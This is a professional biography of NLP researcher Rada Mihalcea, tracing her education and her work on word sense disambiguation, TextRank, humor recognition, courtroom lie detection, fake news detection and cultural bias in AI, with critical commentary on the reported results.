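# Rada Mihalcea: a professional biography

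## From Cluj-Napoca to a doctorate in Dallas, up to 2002

Rada Mihalcea is a Romanian-born computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which develops programs that read, analyze or produce human language. She holds the Janice M. Jenkins Collegiate Professorship in computer science at the University of Michigan and directs its AI Lab. The university's *Shaping the future of AI* ranks the lab among the largest academic AI laboratories in the United States. She is a past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main international scholarly society.

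Mihalcea comes from Cluj-Napoca, a city in Transylvania, and went to school in the last years of communist rule. "The whole school was doing Math Olympiad," she recalled on the Immigrant Computer Scientists Podcast. Girls outnumbered boys on her own Olympiad team. She also grew up around Romanian, Hungarian, Italian, English and French. She later went into computational linguistics, which studies language by computational methods and largely overlaps with NLP. Her own account of that path gives chance a much larger role than Benefunder's profile for prospective donors, *How language conveys sophisticated meaning about our decisions and values*, which presents the field as a natural result of her interests in mathematics and languages.

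Mihalcea studied computing in the Faculty of Automation and Computer Science at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca. She did not go to lectures, and Gupta (2022), in *Episode 33*, highlights her line "I nearly failed my AI class!" from a podcast interview with her. In the same interview, she defended "pen and paper Computer Science", which students can do without a machine, and remembered students who typed programs in zeros and ones.

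Some biographies give 1992 as the year she finished this first degree, but the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca's alumni page, *Rada F. Mihalcea*, lists her in the class of 1997. The podcast's timeline and a Romanian newspaper report, Evenimentul Zilei's *Romanian woman awarded by Obama for her research*, also give 1997. The later date is almost certainly right, since she also left for the United States in 1997 to continue her studies. She may have enrolled in 1992.

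"I wasn't planning on coming to the United States," she said of that move. Because of an administrative mistake at her university, she received an email that she was not supposed to get, and it led her to apply to American graduate schools. The Immigrant Computer Scientists Podcast later opened an episode on chance in research careers with her story. By the end of 1997 she was a graduate student in computer science and engineering at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, Texas. She took her master's degree there in 1999 and her PhD in 2001. (A second doctorate, in linguistics from Oxford, came in 2010.)

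### Which "law"?

At SMU, Mihalcea and her adviser, Dan Moldovan, worked on word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word is intended in a given sentence. For example, "law" has a different meaning in each of the phrases "revise a law", "go into law", "a law of nature" and "run from the law". People pick the right meaning from the surrounding words, usually without noticing, but a program needs a procedure for choosing because the three letters are the same in each case.

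The choice matters when a program has to use the text. When Chklovski (2018) asked Mihalcea about her field in *Learning How Natural Language Processing Is Helping Us Understand Ourselves Better*, she gave machine translation as the traditional example of NLP, but noted that she does not work on it. Translation constantly runs into ambiguity. Navigli (2009) pointed out in *Word Sense Disambiguation* that the Italian word "penna" becomes "feather", "pen" or "author" in English depending on the context.

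A program that chooses among a word's meanings needs a list of them, and Mihalcea and Moldovan took theirs from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English. WordNet gives each meaning a group of synonyms, called a synset, and a short definition with examples, called a gloss. It also links meanings to one another, with upward links leading to more general meanings. In the version they used, "law" had seven senses: the body of laws as a whole, a single legal rule, natural law, a law of nature, legal philosophy, the legal profession, and the police. The second sense links upward to "rule", and the seventh links upward to "force" and "personnel".

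By the late 1990s several groups had programs that identified word senses well, but mostly for a few words chosen in advance. The best of these programs learned from large collections of text. Training one on every word would have required a huge amount of text in which people had already marked the correct senses, and very little existed. Mihalcea and Moldovan wanted to handle any noun, verb, adjective or adverb in ordinary text. They made a start in a 1998 workshop paper, *Word Sense Disambiguation based on Semantic Density*, and presented the fuller method at the ACL's annual meeting in June 1999.

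### The 1999 method

In *A Method for Word Sense Disambiguation of Unrestricted Text*, Mihalcea and Moldovan describe a two-step procedure that works on pairs of words from the same sentence. Their worked example is "revise law".

The first step uses the web in place of the missing marked-up text. The program holds "revise" fixed and makes one list for each of the seven senses of "law", containing the synonyms of that sense and the words for its more general meaning. For each list, it pairs "revise" with every word, sends the pairs as a single query to AltaVista, a leading search engine of the time, and records the number of hits. Because "law" is on all seven lists, any difference in the counts must come from the other words. If people often write about revising rules but never about revising a constabulary, the count for the legal-rule sense goes up and the count for the police sense does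 not.

That is roughly what happened. The legal-rule sense came first with 2,829 hits. Natural law had 648, law of nature 640, the legal profession 397, the body of laws 224, legal philosophy 37 and the police none. The program keeps only the top few senses, which saves a lot of computation later. In this example it kept two, so it dropped law of nature, which had only eight fewer hits than natural law. This did no harm, since neither was the right answer, but it suggests how rough a filter the hit counts could be.

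In the second step the program leaves the web and goes back to WordNet. "Revise" has two senses, to rewrite something and to reorganize or retool it, so with two senses of "law" left there are four combinations to compare. For each one, the program collects the nouns that occur in the glosses of the verb sense and its relatives. These nouns are a rough picture of the things one can do that verb to. It then counts how many of them also appear in the part of WordNet that contains the noun sense. Mihalcea and Moldovan called the resulting score conceptual density:

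$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{|cd_{ij}|} w_k}{\log(\text{descendants}_j)}$$

Here $|cd_{ij}|$ is the number of concepts that verb sense $i$ and noun sense $j$ have in common, and $w_k$ is the weight of each one, set by the level in the verb's hierarchy where the noun appeared. A noun sense with a very large number of words under it will share some of them with almost any verb, so the program divides by the logarithm of that number, $\text{descendants}_j$. They chose the logarithm because the number of words grows exponentially with depth. They also tried a few other formulas and kept this one because it did best on several examples.

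For "revise law", the rewriting sense of "revise" shared five concepts with the legal-rule sense of "law" and four with the natural-law sense. After correction for size, the scores were 0.30 and 0.28. The reorganizing sense of "revise" shared no concepts with either. The program therefore narrowly chose "rewrite" and "legal rule", the same senses the human annotators chose.

### How well it worked

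The annotators' choices came from SemCor, a collection of English text in which people had marked words with their WordNet senses. Mihalcea and Moldovan drew 384 word pairs from its first two files: 200 of a verb and a noun, 127 of an adjective and a noun, and 57 of an adverb and a verb. They compared the results with a baseline that always picks the first sense in WordNet, normally the most common one. The figures are percentages of words assigned the correct sense.

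| | Web counts only | Both steps | Always the most common sense | Both steps, correct sense in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 76 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 96 |
| Verbs | 60 | 67 | 62.5 | 79 |
| Adjectives | 79.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 93 |
| Adverbs | 87 | 87 | 84.3 | 97 |
| Average | not given | 80.1 | 77 | 91.5 |

Always choosing a word's most common sense is a hard baseline to beat, because most words appear in that sense most of the time. This baseline ignores context and still reaches 77% accuracy, about three points below the new method's 80.1%. On adjectives, the new method did slightly worse than the baseline.

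The web counts were also not enough on their own. They scored below the rival on nouns and verbs, and the plain average of the first column is under 76%. The second step, which used WordNet's glosses, raised nouns by ten points and verbs by seven. Adjectives and adverbs had no such gain, because WordNet arranges them in small clusters with no hierarchy to count over. The 80.1% is a plain average of the four rows, so adverbs, with only 57 pairs, count as much as nouns.

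Mihalcea and Moldovan knew of only one earlier method for unrestricted text, by Stetina and colleagues in 1998. It averaged 80%, which is practically the same as their own result, though they acknowledged that methods are difficult to compare when they differ in approach and in the words they cover. The last column may be more useful, because a search engine can keep more than one possible meaning, and the right one is among the two best candidates about nine times in ten.

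Some of the program's errors were reasonable guesses. Given only the words "protect court", it chose the room where a court sits, while the annotators, who had the whole sentence, chose the assembly that conducts judicial business. Mihalcea and Moldovan also tried adding up the scores across a longer sentence, "The bombs caused damage but no injuries." The program agreed with the annotators on "bomb", "cause" and "damage". For "injury", it chose an accident that results in physical harm, and they chose the harm itself. Mihalcea and Moldovan defended the program's choice and attributed the mismatch to WordNet, whose distinctions are so fine that people may not agree on them either. That is a fair complaint, but if the marking is partly arbitrary, some of the program's correct answers were also luck.

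Nobody can rerun the test because AltaVista is gone, but the idea of treating the whole web as evidence of how people use words lasted. Adam Kilgarriff and Gregory Grefenstette cited Mihalcea and Moldovan in their introduction to a journal's special issue on the web as a corpus. Frank Keller and Mirella Lapata also cited them in a paper on using web counts to estimate the frequency of word pairs missing from ordinary collections of text.

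### From word meanings to answers

The rest of her work at SMU applied word meanings to search. An ordinary search engine of the period matched strings of letters, so a query about the law of nature could return pages about the police. In 2000, Mihalcea and Moldovan described a system that indexed documents by both word and word sense in *Semantic Indexing using WordNet Senses*, and they found that it retrieved more effectively than an index of words alone. Her dissertation on the same subject, with Moldovan as adviser, was titled "Turning Implicit Knowledge into Explicit Knowledge via Word Semantics: a Model for Information Retrieval", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Rada Flavia Mihalcea*. The implicit knowledge is presumably the meaning that a reader supplies without thinking, which a search program can use only if it is written down. By then she had also won best-paper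 awards at the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society's conference in 1999 and 2000, according to the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca.

The best-known system she worked on as a student was Falcon, a team project that SMU entered in the question-answering contest at the ninth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in November 2000. TREC is a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which research groups compare their systems on a common task. In this contest, a system received a question in plain English and had to return a short snippet of text containing the answer, rather than a list of documents that might contain it, as a search engine usually does. Teams could enter snippets of up to 50 bytes, about eight English words, or up to 250 bytes.

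Falcon answered about 65% of the questions and the next best systems about 42%, Ellen Voorhees wrote in her overview in NIST's *Proceedings*. The previous year's best score had been slightly higher, but the organizers had written those questions specially for the contest. In 2000 they used questions from real users, which proved considerably harder, and Voorhees judged Falcon's result a very significant improvement. She credited it to a mix of NLP techniques and abductive reasoning, which means working back from a statement to the assumptions that would best explain it.

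It is hard to say how much Mihalcea contributed to Falcon's 23-point lead. TREC's *Table of Contents* lists nine authors for the Falcon paper, all from SMU, with Sanda Harabagiu first, Moldovan second and Mihalcea fourth. Mihalcea had also co-authored Lasso, the 1999 entry from Moldovan and Harabagiu's group. The lead was a group result and should not be read as a measure of her own research on word senses.

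She continued to work on word senses while finishing her doctorate. In July 2001 she and Moldovan had a paper, *Pattern Learning and Active Feature Selection for Word Sense Disambiguation*, at SENSEVAL-2, a workshop in Toulouse for evaluating disambiguation systems. She received her PhD that year. In 2002 she was briefly a visiting assistant professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Dallas before joining the faculty of the University of North Texas that same year.

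## The University of North Texas years, 2002 to 2013

Mihalcea worked for eleven years at the University of North Texas (UNT) in Denton, north of Dallas. She was still an assistant professor in June 2007, when she gave a talk in her home city on Wikipedia and word senses, and had become an associate professor by July 2009.

At first she continued her research from SMU. In 2003 the US National Science Foundation gave her an exploratory grant to look for ways to disambiguate every word in ordinary text, according to grant records on Neurotree, a website that traces academic careers. By 2004 she and two colleagues were trying PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, on a network of word meanings. She and Paul Tarau, a UNT computer scientist, also applied the idea to the words and sentences of a single document. They presented this method, TextRank, in Barcelona in July 2004, and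 it became her best-known work.

### How text becomes a graph

PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a vote for the second page, and votes from important pages count more. In *TextRank*, Mihalcea and Tarau (2004) replaced the pages with pieces of text. Their method needs a graph, a set of points (vertices) with links between some of them.

To find keywords, the program makes each word a vertex. It first labels the parts of speech and keeps only nouns and adjectives. It then links two words if they occur close together anywhere in the text. A word that occurs five times is still one vertex, with links from all five places. The score of a word $V_i$ depends on the scores of its neighbors, $N(V_i)$:

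$$S(V_i) = (1-d) + d \sum_{V_j \in N(V_i)} \frac{S(V_j)}{\deg(V_j)}$$

Here $\deg(V_j)$ is the number of links $V_j$ has, so each word divides its score equally among its neighbors. The constant $d$ is 0.85, as in PageRank, where it stands for the chance that someone browsing the web follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. In a text, it gives even a word with no links a score of 0.15.

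The definition is circular because every score depends on other scores, so the program gives each word a starting score of 1 and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing, usually after 20 to 30 rounds. The starting values don't affect the result.

Suppose a text has four words, with links A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C. After one round, A has 1.85 and D has 0.43. After two rounds, A falls to 1.25 because its neighbors' scores dropped in the first round. The scores eventually settle at about 1.47 for A, 0.98 for B and C, and 0.57 for D. These scores satisfy the formula. D's only neighbor is A, whose 1.47 is split three ways, so D gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.49 = 0.57. A gets half of B's score, half of C's and all of D's, which makes 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.49 + 0.49 + 0.57) = 1.47.

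These scores are nearly proportional to the number of links. A, B, C and D have three, two, two and one, and if $d$ were 1 the scores would be exactly proportional: 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The same is true of any connected graph with undirected links. So much of a word's rank probably comes from how many different words it appears next to, and the repeated voting may add less than the comparison with the web suggests.

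For summaries, the vertices are whole sentences, and the program links two sentences if they have words in common. Some pairs share much more than others, so each link gets a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of words shared by } S_i \text{ and } S_j}{\log|S_i| + \log|S_j|}$$

The lengths of the two sentences, $|S_i|$ and $|S_j|$, are there to stop long sentences from winning just because they contain more words. A sentence then divides its score in proportion to the weights, where a word would have divided it equally:

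$$S(V_i) = (1-d) + d \sum_{V_j \in N(V_i)} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{V_k \in N(V_j)} w_{jk}} S(V_j)$$

If a sentence has two links with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, three quarters of what it passes on goes along the stronger link. The program puts the highest-scoring sentences in the summary.

### The keyword test

Mihalcea and Tarau tested the keyword version of TextRank on 500 abstracts of computing papers from Inspec, a database of scientific literature. Professional indexers had already chosen keywords for each abstract. The leading system at the time, which Anette Hulth had published in 2003, learned from examples. Hulth had used 1,000 other abstracts for training and 500 more for development, while TextRank needed neither set.

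For each abstract, the program kept the top-scoring third of the words and joined adjacent ones, so "Matlab" and "code" became "Matlab code". In one short abstract about systems of linear equations, the most frequent word was "systems", which would make a poor keyword. TextRank ranked "numbers" and "inequations" highest and produced six phrases. Five were on the indexers' list of seven, and the sixth was "natural numbers", where the indexers had "set of natural numbers".

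In the results below, precision is the percentage of the program's keywords that the indexers also chose, and recall is the percentage of the indexers' keywords that the program found. The F-measure combines the two. The window is how close two words must be for the program to link them, so a window of two links only adjacent words.

| Method | Keywords per abstract | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
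|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank, window of 2 | 13.7 | 31.2 | 43.1 | 36.2 |
| TextRank, window of 3 | 13.4 | 28.2 | 38.6 | 32.6 |
| TextRank, window of 10 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 32.2 |
| Hulth, word sequences | 15.6 | 25.2 | 51.7 | 33.9 |
| Hulth, noun phrases | 9.6 | 29.7 | 37.2 | 33.0 |
| Hulth, part-of-speech patterns | 14.0 | 21.7 | 39.9 | 28.1 |

TextRank beat the best trained system by 2.3 points, but only with a window of two, and it fell behind with a window of three. Mihalcea and Tarau also tried several word filters before settling on nouns and adjectives. Since they worked only with the 500 test abstracts, they seem to have picked the best settings on the same texts that produced the winning score, which makes the lead less secure than it looks. It is still impressive that a method with no training scored no more than two points below Hulth's best result at any window size they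 tried.

Nobody could have scored 100% on recall, because the indexers were free to choose keywords that do not appear in the abstract.

### The summary test

Mihalcea and Tarau tested TextRank's summaries on 567 news articles from the 2002 round of the Document Understanding Conferences, another NIST evaluation. Fifteen systems had already produced 100-word summaries of these articles. A program called ROUGE scored each summary by counting the words it shared with summaries written by people. The table lists the scores for the five best systems, TextRank, and a baseline that copies the first 100 words of each article.

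| System | All words | Word stems, without common words |
|---|---|---|
| S27 | 0.4814 | 0.4405 |
| S31 | 0.4715 | 0.4160 |
| TextRank | 0.4708 | 0.4229 |
| S28 | 0.4703 | 0.4346 |
| S21 | 0.4683 | 0.4222 |
| First 100 words | 0.4599 | 0.4162 |
| S29 | 0.4502 | 0.4019 |

TextRank came third on both measures, but its lead over the baseline was only about 0.01. One of the five best systems did worse than the baseline. This baseline is hard to beat because reporters put the main facts first. The most-common-sense baseline in word sense disambiguation is also hard to beat.

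One article was about Hurricane Gilbert's approach to the Dominican Republic. TextRank picked four of its 21 lines, and the resulting summary had the second-highest ROUGE score when compared with those of the 15 other systems. Mihalcea and Tarau note that one of the four had too few links to stand out by a simple count, and they take this as evidence that the method goes beyond counting. That may be so, but the links are weighted, so a few strong ones can count as much as many weak ones.

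### What TextRank cannot do

The Gilbert summary also shows the method's main limitation, which is that TextRank cannot shorten a sentence, combine two of them or supply a word that the text does not contain. It copied a whole sentence with the storm's latitude, longitude and distance from two cities. Both people who summarized the article left out the coordinates, and one of them included only one distance.

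TextRank also compares words without regard to meaning, so it links two sentences that use "law" in different senses but not two that make the same point in different words. Near-duplicate sentences raise each other's scores, so both can end up in the summary. The keyword version relies on some linguistic knowledge, since its results were much worse when Mihalcea and Tarau left out the part-of-speech labels.

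Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, can now write summaries in their own words. TextRank remains useful for people who want a method that needs little computing power and no training, or a summary whose every sentence comes from the original. Skeptric's *TextRank* (2022), a data science blog post, recommends it as a valuable tool but warns that it needs tuning for each application, which fits the results for different window sizes. Researchers regard TextRank highly, and Paper Digest's *Most Influential EMNLP 2004 Paper* (2026) ranks it first among papers from the 2004 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).

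### Wikipedia as a source of word senses

TextRank did not need training examples. For her work on word senses, Mihalcea looked for an easy source of them and found one in Wikipedia. When a volunteer writes that a lawyer was admitted to the "bar" and links the word to the article on the legal profession, the link shows which sense the writer meant. Other writers link "bar" to articles on music, pubs or sandbanks.

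In *Using Wikipedia for Automatic Word Sense Disambiguation*, Mihalcea (2007) collected these links from a March 2006 copy of the encyclopedia. For "bar" she had 1,108 usable examples that pointed to 40 different labels. Annotators matched the labels by hand to nine WordNet senses, which is far less work than marking 1,108 sentences. She then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to predict a word's sense from the surrounding words.

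Across 30 nouns, the classifier chose the correct sense 84.65% of the time, compared with 72.58% for always choosing the most common one. Accuracy rose from 47% to 83% for "bar", stayed at 97% for "bank", because nearly every link was to the financial kind, and fell slightly for "post", which had only 33 examples. The test examples also came from Wikipedia, where the mix of senses matched that of the standard SENSEVAL test collections only moderately (a correlation of 0.51), so a program trained on Wikipedia might do less well on other kinds of text.

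The same year, Mihalcea and Andras Csomai described Wikify!, a system that adds Wikipedia links to any document. It picks out the terms that deserve a link, then chooses an article for each. The second step is word sense disambiguation with articles in place of dictionary senses. Earlier automatic linking, such as Google's AutoLink, had drawn complaints about changing people's pages for commercial gain. *Learning to Link with Wikipedia* (2008) argues that linking to a non-profit encyclopedia avoids most of that problem, and cites Wikify! as the only previous attempt to use Wikipedia this way.

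### Emotion and humor

Mihalcea also began to study the emotions and opinions expressed in text. With Carlo Strapparava, a researcher in Trento, Italy, she organized a 2007 evaluation in which programs had to identify the emotions in news headlines. NSF grants in 2008 and 2009 supported her work on opinions. Many words are opinionated in one sense and neutral in another, but most word lists for detecting opinions give each word a single label. "Cold" expresses a judgment in "a cold reply" but not in "cold water", so her project labeled the senses separately.

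Mihalcea also worked on humor, a more unusual subject. Most earlier humor programs produced jokes, and very few tried to recognize them. For *Learning to Laugh (Automatically)*, Mihalcea and Strapparava (2006) started with ten one-liners, searched for web pages that contained them, took more one-liners from those pages and repeated the process. After removing duplicates, they had 16,000. They then trained classifiers to tell the jokes from four kinds of serious sentence of similar length. In a later survey, *Computational Humour*, Strapparava, Stock and Mihalcea singled out humor's connection to emotion as particularly interesting.

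There were equal numbers of jokes and serious sentences, so guessing would be right half the time. The best combination of features reached 97% accuracy in telling jokes from Reuters headlines, 85% from proverbs, 82% from statements of common sense and 79% from sentences in a general collection of British English. Mihalcea and Strapparava had expected headlines and proverbs to be hardest to distinguish from jokes because they are also creative, and were surprised that ordinary sentences were harder.

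Most of this success came from vocabulary. The word "you" appears in more than a quarter of the one-liners, and headlines rarely address the reader, so the 97% probably reflects the style of headlines more than humor. Without the vocabulary, three features that linguists associate with jokes (alliteration, opposites and sexual slang) gave only 54% accuracy against proverbs.

Mihalcea and Strapparava also examined a sample of 50 jokes by hand to see what their classifier was missing. About half depended on irony, half on common knowledge and a fifth on a word with two meanings, with some overlap. One of their examples is "Change is inevitable, except from a vending machine." A reader has to notice that "change" switches meaning halfway through, which the classifier had no way to do.

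She turned this work into a second doctorate while holding her job in Texas. The University of Oxford's *Dr Rada Mihalcea awarded a US Presidential Early Career Award for Engineers* (2009) lists her as a doctoral student in linguistics under Stephen Pulman. *Characterizing Humour* (2007), which she wrote with Pulman, won second prize for best paper at a conference in Mexico City. Her thesis, *The language of humour* (2010), compares vocabulary with models of incongruity, the clash between what a listener expects and what a joke delivers. Each helped to recognize humor, and they worked better together. She took this as support for linguists' theories that humor comes mainly from incongruity and language specific to jokes.

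### Offices, a book and the CAREER award

Mihalcea was president of the ACL's special interest group on the lexicon from 2004 to 2007, according to her staff page at the University of North Texas. The group brings together researchers who work on words and their meanings. One of its main events was Senseval, a series of evaluations in which she had taken part as a student. The 2004 edition had fourteen tasks, and she obtained an NSF grant to help students attend. She co-chaired the program of EMNLP in 2009 and of the ACL's annual meeting in 2011, according to the University of Michigan's *Rada Mihalcea receives Distinguished Faculty Achievement Award*.

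In 2011 she and Dragomir Radev, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, published the book *Graph-Based Natural Language Processing and Information Retrieval*. The author's note on the bookseller Hugendubel's page for the book describes her as leader of the Language and Information Technologies group at UNT. Graph methods later featured in the citations for her ACM and ACL fellowships.

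Her work on word senses, however, earned her the largest honors of this period. In 2008 she won an NSF CAREER award, a five-year grant for younger faculty who combine research with teaching. The NSF received more than 2,500 proposals that year and made 455 awards. Her project returned to a problem she had met in 1999, how finely a dictionary should divide a word's meanings. Dictionaries differ on this, and she proposed that the right division depends on the task. A translation program, for instance, needs to separate two senses of an English word only if the other language has different words for them. She planned to combine dictionaries from several languages and to build a reading aid for people learning English.

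### The presidential award

The CAREER award made her eligible for the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honor for researchers at the start of their independent careers. President Clinton established it in 1996. Nobody can apply for it (*PECASE Funds Photonics Work*, 2009). Nine federal departments and agencies nominate candidates, and the White House science office coordinates the process. The criteria are innovative research and service to the community through scientific leadership, teaching or outreach. Winners receive research funding for up to five years, worth as much as $1 million at the time.

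The NSF chooses all its nominees from CAREER award holders, according to ScienceBlog's *Obama bestows highest presidential honor on early career scientists and engineers*. Mihalcea was one of 20 NSF nominees among the 100 winners in her round. The citation in the NSF's *Rada F. Mihalcea* praises her "leading-edge research on word sense disambiguation" and her commitment to education and community service, but does not mention TextRank.

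Sources give three different years for the award. The NSF's official record has 2008, and UNT's research magazine has 2009 (University of North Texas, *Top Young Scientist*, 2010). Michael Burgess, a Texas congressman, called it a 2010 award when he congratulated her in the Congressional Record (*Congratulating Dr. Rada Mihalcea on Being Awarded the Presidential Early Career Awards*, 2010). The years differ because the award process was slow. President Obama named the winners on July 9, 2009 (White House, *President Honors Outstanding Early-Career Scientists*, 2009), and received them in the East Room on January 13, 2010. The July announcement does not label the round with a year, but the White House had called the previous round the 2007 awards, so hers is the 2008 award.

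Burgess also said that nobody teaching at a Dallas–Fort Worth university had won it before her. *Presidential honors*, an article in UNT's magazine *The North Texan*, contains the narrower claim that she was the only such winner in that round. The award later gave her the idea for a similar prize in Cluj. She left UNT for the University of Michigan in 2013 and continued the CAREER project there until 2015.

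## Research at Michigan, from lie detection to culture in language models, 2013 to 2026

Mihalcea joined the University of Michigan in 2013. Her group there, the Language and Information Technologies (LIT) Lab, has almost the same name as the one she led in Texas. She had worked mostly on the meaning of words, but at Michigan she increasingly studied what can be learned about people from the words they use. This work is part of computational social science, which uses computers to study people and societies through large collections of text and other data.

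Her research on humor and emotion had already moved partly in this direction, as had a 2009 paper with Strapparava on recognizing lies in writing. In 2014 she and several colleagues published a dataset for studying lies that included thermal and physiological measurements as well as language. The weakness of most such datasets is that volunteers lie on request and have little to lose.

### Lies in court

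Mihalcea said that "it's difficult to create a setting that motivates people to truly lie." She and Mihai Burzo, a mechanical engineer at the university's Flint campus, therefore turned to recordings of real trials, where a defendant may go to prison. Their team collected about 120 short clips of defendants and witnesses, some from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The team labeled half of the clips as lies, based largely on the verdicts.

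According to the University of Michigan's *Lie-detecting software uses real court case data* (2015), the researchers transcribed the speech, including every "um" and "uh", and counted how often each speaker used particular words and types of words. They also watched the clips and recorded nine kinds of movement of the head, eyes, brows, mouth and hands. A classifier then learned which combinations of words and movements went with the clips labeled as lies.

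Using both words and gestures, the program was correct up to 75% of the time, while people scored just above 50%. Speakers scowled or grimaced in 30% of the lying clips and 10% of the truthful ones. They looked straight at the questioner in 70% of the lying clips and 60% of the truthful ones, and gestured with both hands in 40% and 25%, respectively. "People are poor lie detectors," Mihalcea said. She attributed this to listeners attending to the overall message and not counting how often someone says "I" or looks up.

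The human score is less certain than the announcement suggests. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) summarizes the same study but lists scores of 60–75% for the program, depending on the method, and 62% for people. That would reduce the program's largest lead over people from about 25 points to 13.

### Who was really lying?

In a 2020 follow-up, *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues explained how the team labeled its clips. They took deceptive clips from defendants found guilty and from testimony in favor of guilty suspects. Truthful clips came from witnesses whose statements the police had verified and from exonerated prisoners. They acknowledge that nobody can be certain about every clip, and their test assumes that every verdict is correct.

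The exonerated prisoners in the collection show that courts make mistakes. Under this system, a wrongly convicted defendant's denial counts as a lie until someone overturns the conviction. Şen and colleagues cite 873 exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2012.

A bigger problem may be that the labels partly follow people's roles in the trial. Many of the lies came from defendants, while many of the truthful statements came from witnesses and exonerated prisoners, so a program could score well by telling these groups apart. The word most typical of the deceptive speakers was "not", and "no" and "never" were also typical. Şen and colleagues suggest that the deceptive speakers were denying accusations while the truthful ones described past events, but an innocent defendant would also have to deny the accusation.

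The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 121 clips show only 59 people. The original test held back one clip at a time, so the program could have learned from other clips of the same person. The follow-up prevented this by holding back all of one person's clips at a time. The program then classified about 49 of the 59 people correctly (83%) when humans had coded the gestures, and 43 (73%) when the process was fully automated. Answering "truthful" every time would have been right for 35 (59%).

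The 83% came from facial movements and the sound of the voice, and adding the words made the result worse. With careful transcripts alone, the program reached 64% at best. It reached 72% with automatic transcripts, although these had errors amounting to about 60% of the words and also included the questioner's speech. The difference amounts to only about four people and may be due to chance. If it is real, the program was probably picking up something other than lies in what the speakers said.

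Three human judges averaged 72% on the full videos, so the fully automatic system beat them by only one point. Even that comparison is doubtful, because every score for the judges is a multiple of one thirteenth, which is impossible for a test on 59 people. The human average seems to come from a test on fewer people.

The reported signs of lying also changed. In 2015 the team reported that liars moved their hands more and said "um" more often. In the follow-up, using the same collection, truth-tellers moved their hands more, and "um" was the word most typical of truthful speakers.

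### Other kinds of lies

A lie detector is useful only if it works on people and situations outside its training data. The team tested this in *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015), using a second collection of 56 clips from trials and 62 from television. In some of the television clips, an interviewer asked passersby about a film that did not exist, and they made up an opinion. The researchers trained the program on one kind of clip and tested it on the other. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the score for always giving the more common label.

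| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Both kinds | 77.1 | 50.0 |
| Trials | Trials | 82.1 | 55.4 |
| Television | Television | 79.0 | 54.8 |
| Trials | Television | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Television | Trials | 58.9 | 55.4 |

The program lost almost all of its advantage when the situation changed, so most of what it had learned was apparently specific to courtrooms or to television interviews.

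Other researchers have since found much the same. In *MultiModal Deception Detection* (2020), Belavadi, Zhou and colleagues used the courtroom clips, videos of people giving true or false opinions of films, and videos of people denying that they had stolen $50 in a staged theft. They found no reasonable evidence that such systems work across different kinds of lying. In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2024), Guo, Yu and colleagues compared many designs on four collections, including the courtroom one. Their best average accuracy on a collection that the program had not trained on was just under 60%.

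Later programs have done better than the original on the courtroom clips. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8%. But the same system averaged only 60% when its developers trained it on two other collections and tested it on a third. So later work has reproduced the 75% on these clips, but has not shown that a program can detect lies in general. The Michigan team hoped that its system might one day help juries and security agents, but an error rate of 40% on unfamiliar material is far too high for that.

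### Fake news

For *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017), Mihalcea and colleagues including Pérez-Rosas and Kleinberg started with 240 genuine articles on six subjects, such as politics, sports and technology. They paid online workers to write a false version of each in a journalistic style. In one pair, Nintendo's new game console costs $299 in the true article and $99 in the false one. The researchers also collected 100 real and 100 fake articles about celebrities from the web.

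The program analyzed style and vocabulary without checking facts. With all its features, it classified 74% of the general articles correctly, compared with 70% and 71% for two human judges. On celebrity news it scored 73%, and the judges scored 77% and 80%. Its best result was 78%, on the general articles, when it used only measures of reading difficulty.

Those measures may have distinguished professional journalists from paid amateurs more than true stories from false ones. The measures did no better than guessing on celebrity news, where the fake stories came from real websites. When the team trained the program on one collection and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%.

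### Why AI is "WEIRD"

Her interest in values and culture also dates from her early years at Michigan. *Values in Words* (2015), which she co-wrote, is about the personal values that people reveal in their own writing. Once large language models were in use around the world, she could ask a related question about whose knowledge and values the models had learned.

In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) argue that AI mostly reflects a small part of the world. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan coined the acronym WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) in 2010 to point out that many psychological studies covered few kinds of people.

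The argument starts from the anthropological claim that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to learning from one another across generations and cultures. If everyone consults the same few models, and those models reflect only a few cultures, much of that cultural variety could disappear.

The ten co-authors then go through the stages of building an AI system. Developers take most of their data from the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access, about 37% of the world's population. Annotators then label the data, and a 2018 survey of the most popular platform for this work found that 75% of its annotators were in the United States and 16% in India. Most tests of the models favor English and Western culture, so a model can score well and still fail in other languages and cultures. Companies also have little reason to fix this, because they expect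 more profit from rich countries and major languages.

In one of the paper's invented examples, an 11-year-old boy in Romania asks an AI system for male role models, and it suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because of his lasting impact on the country's history. Ceaușescu did have that impact, but few people who know that history firsthand would recommend him to a child.

The paper proposes AI "for everyone, with everyone, by everyone" as a remedy. This means checking that models work equally well for different groups, collecting data with the communities it describes, and involving those communities in designing the systems.

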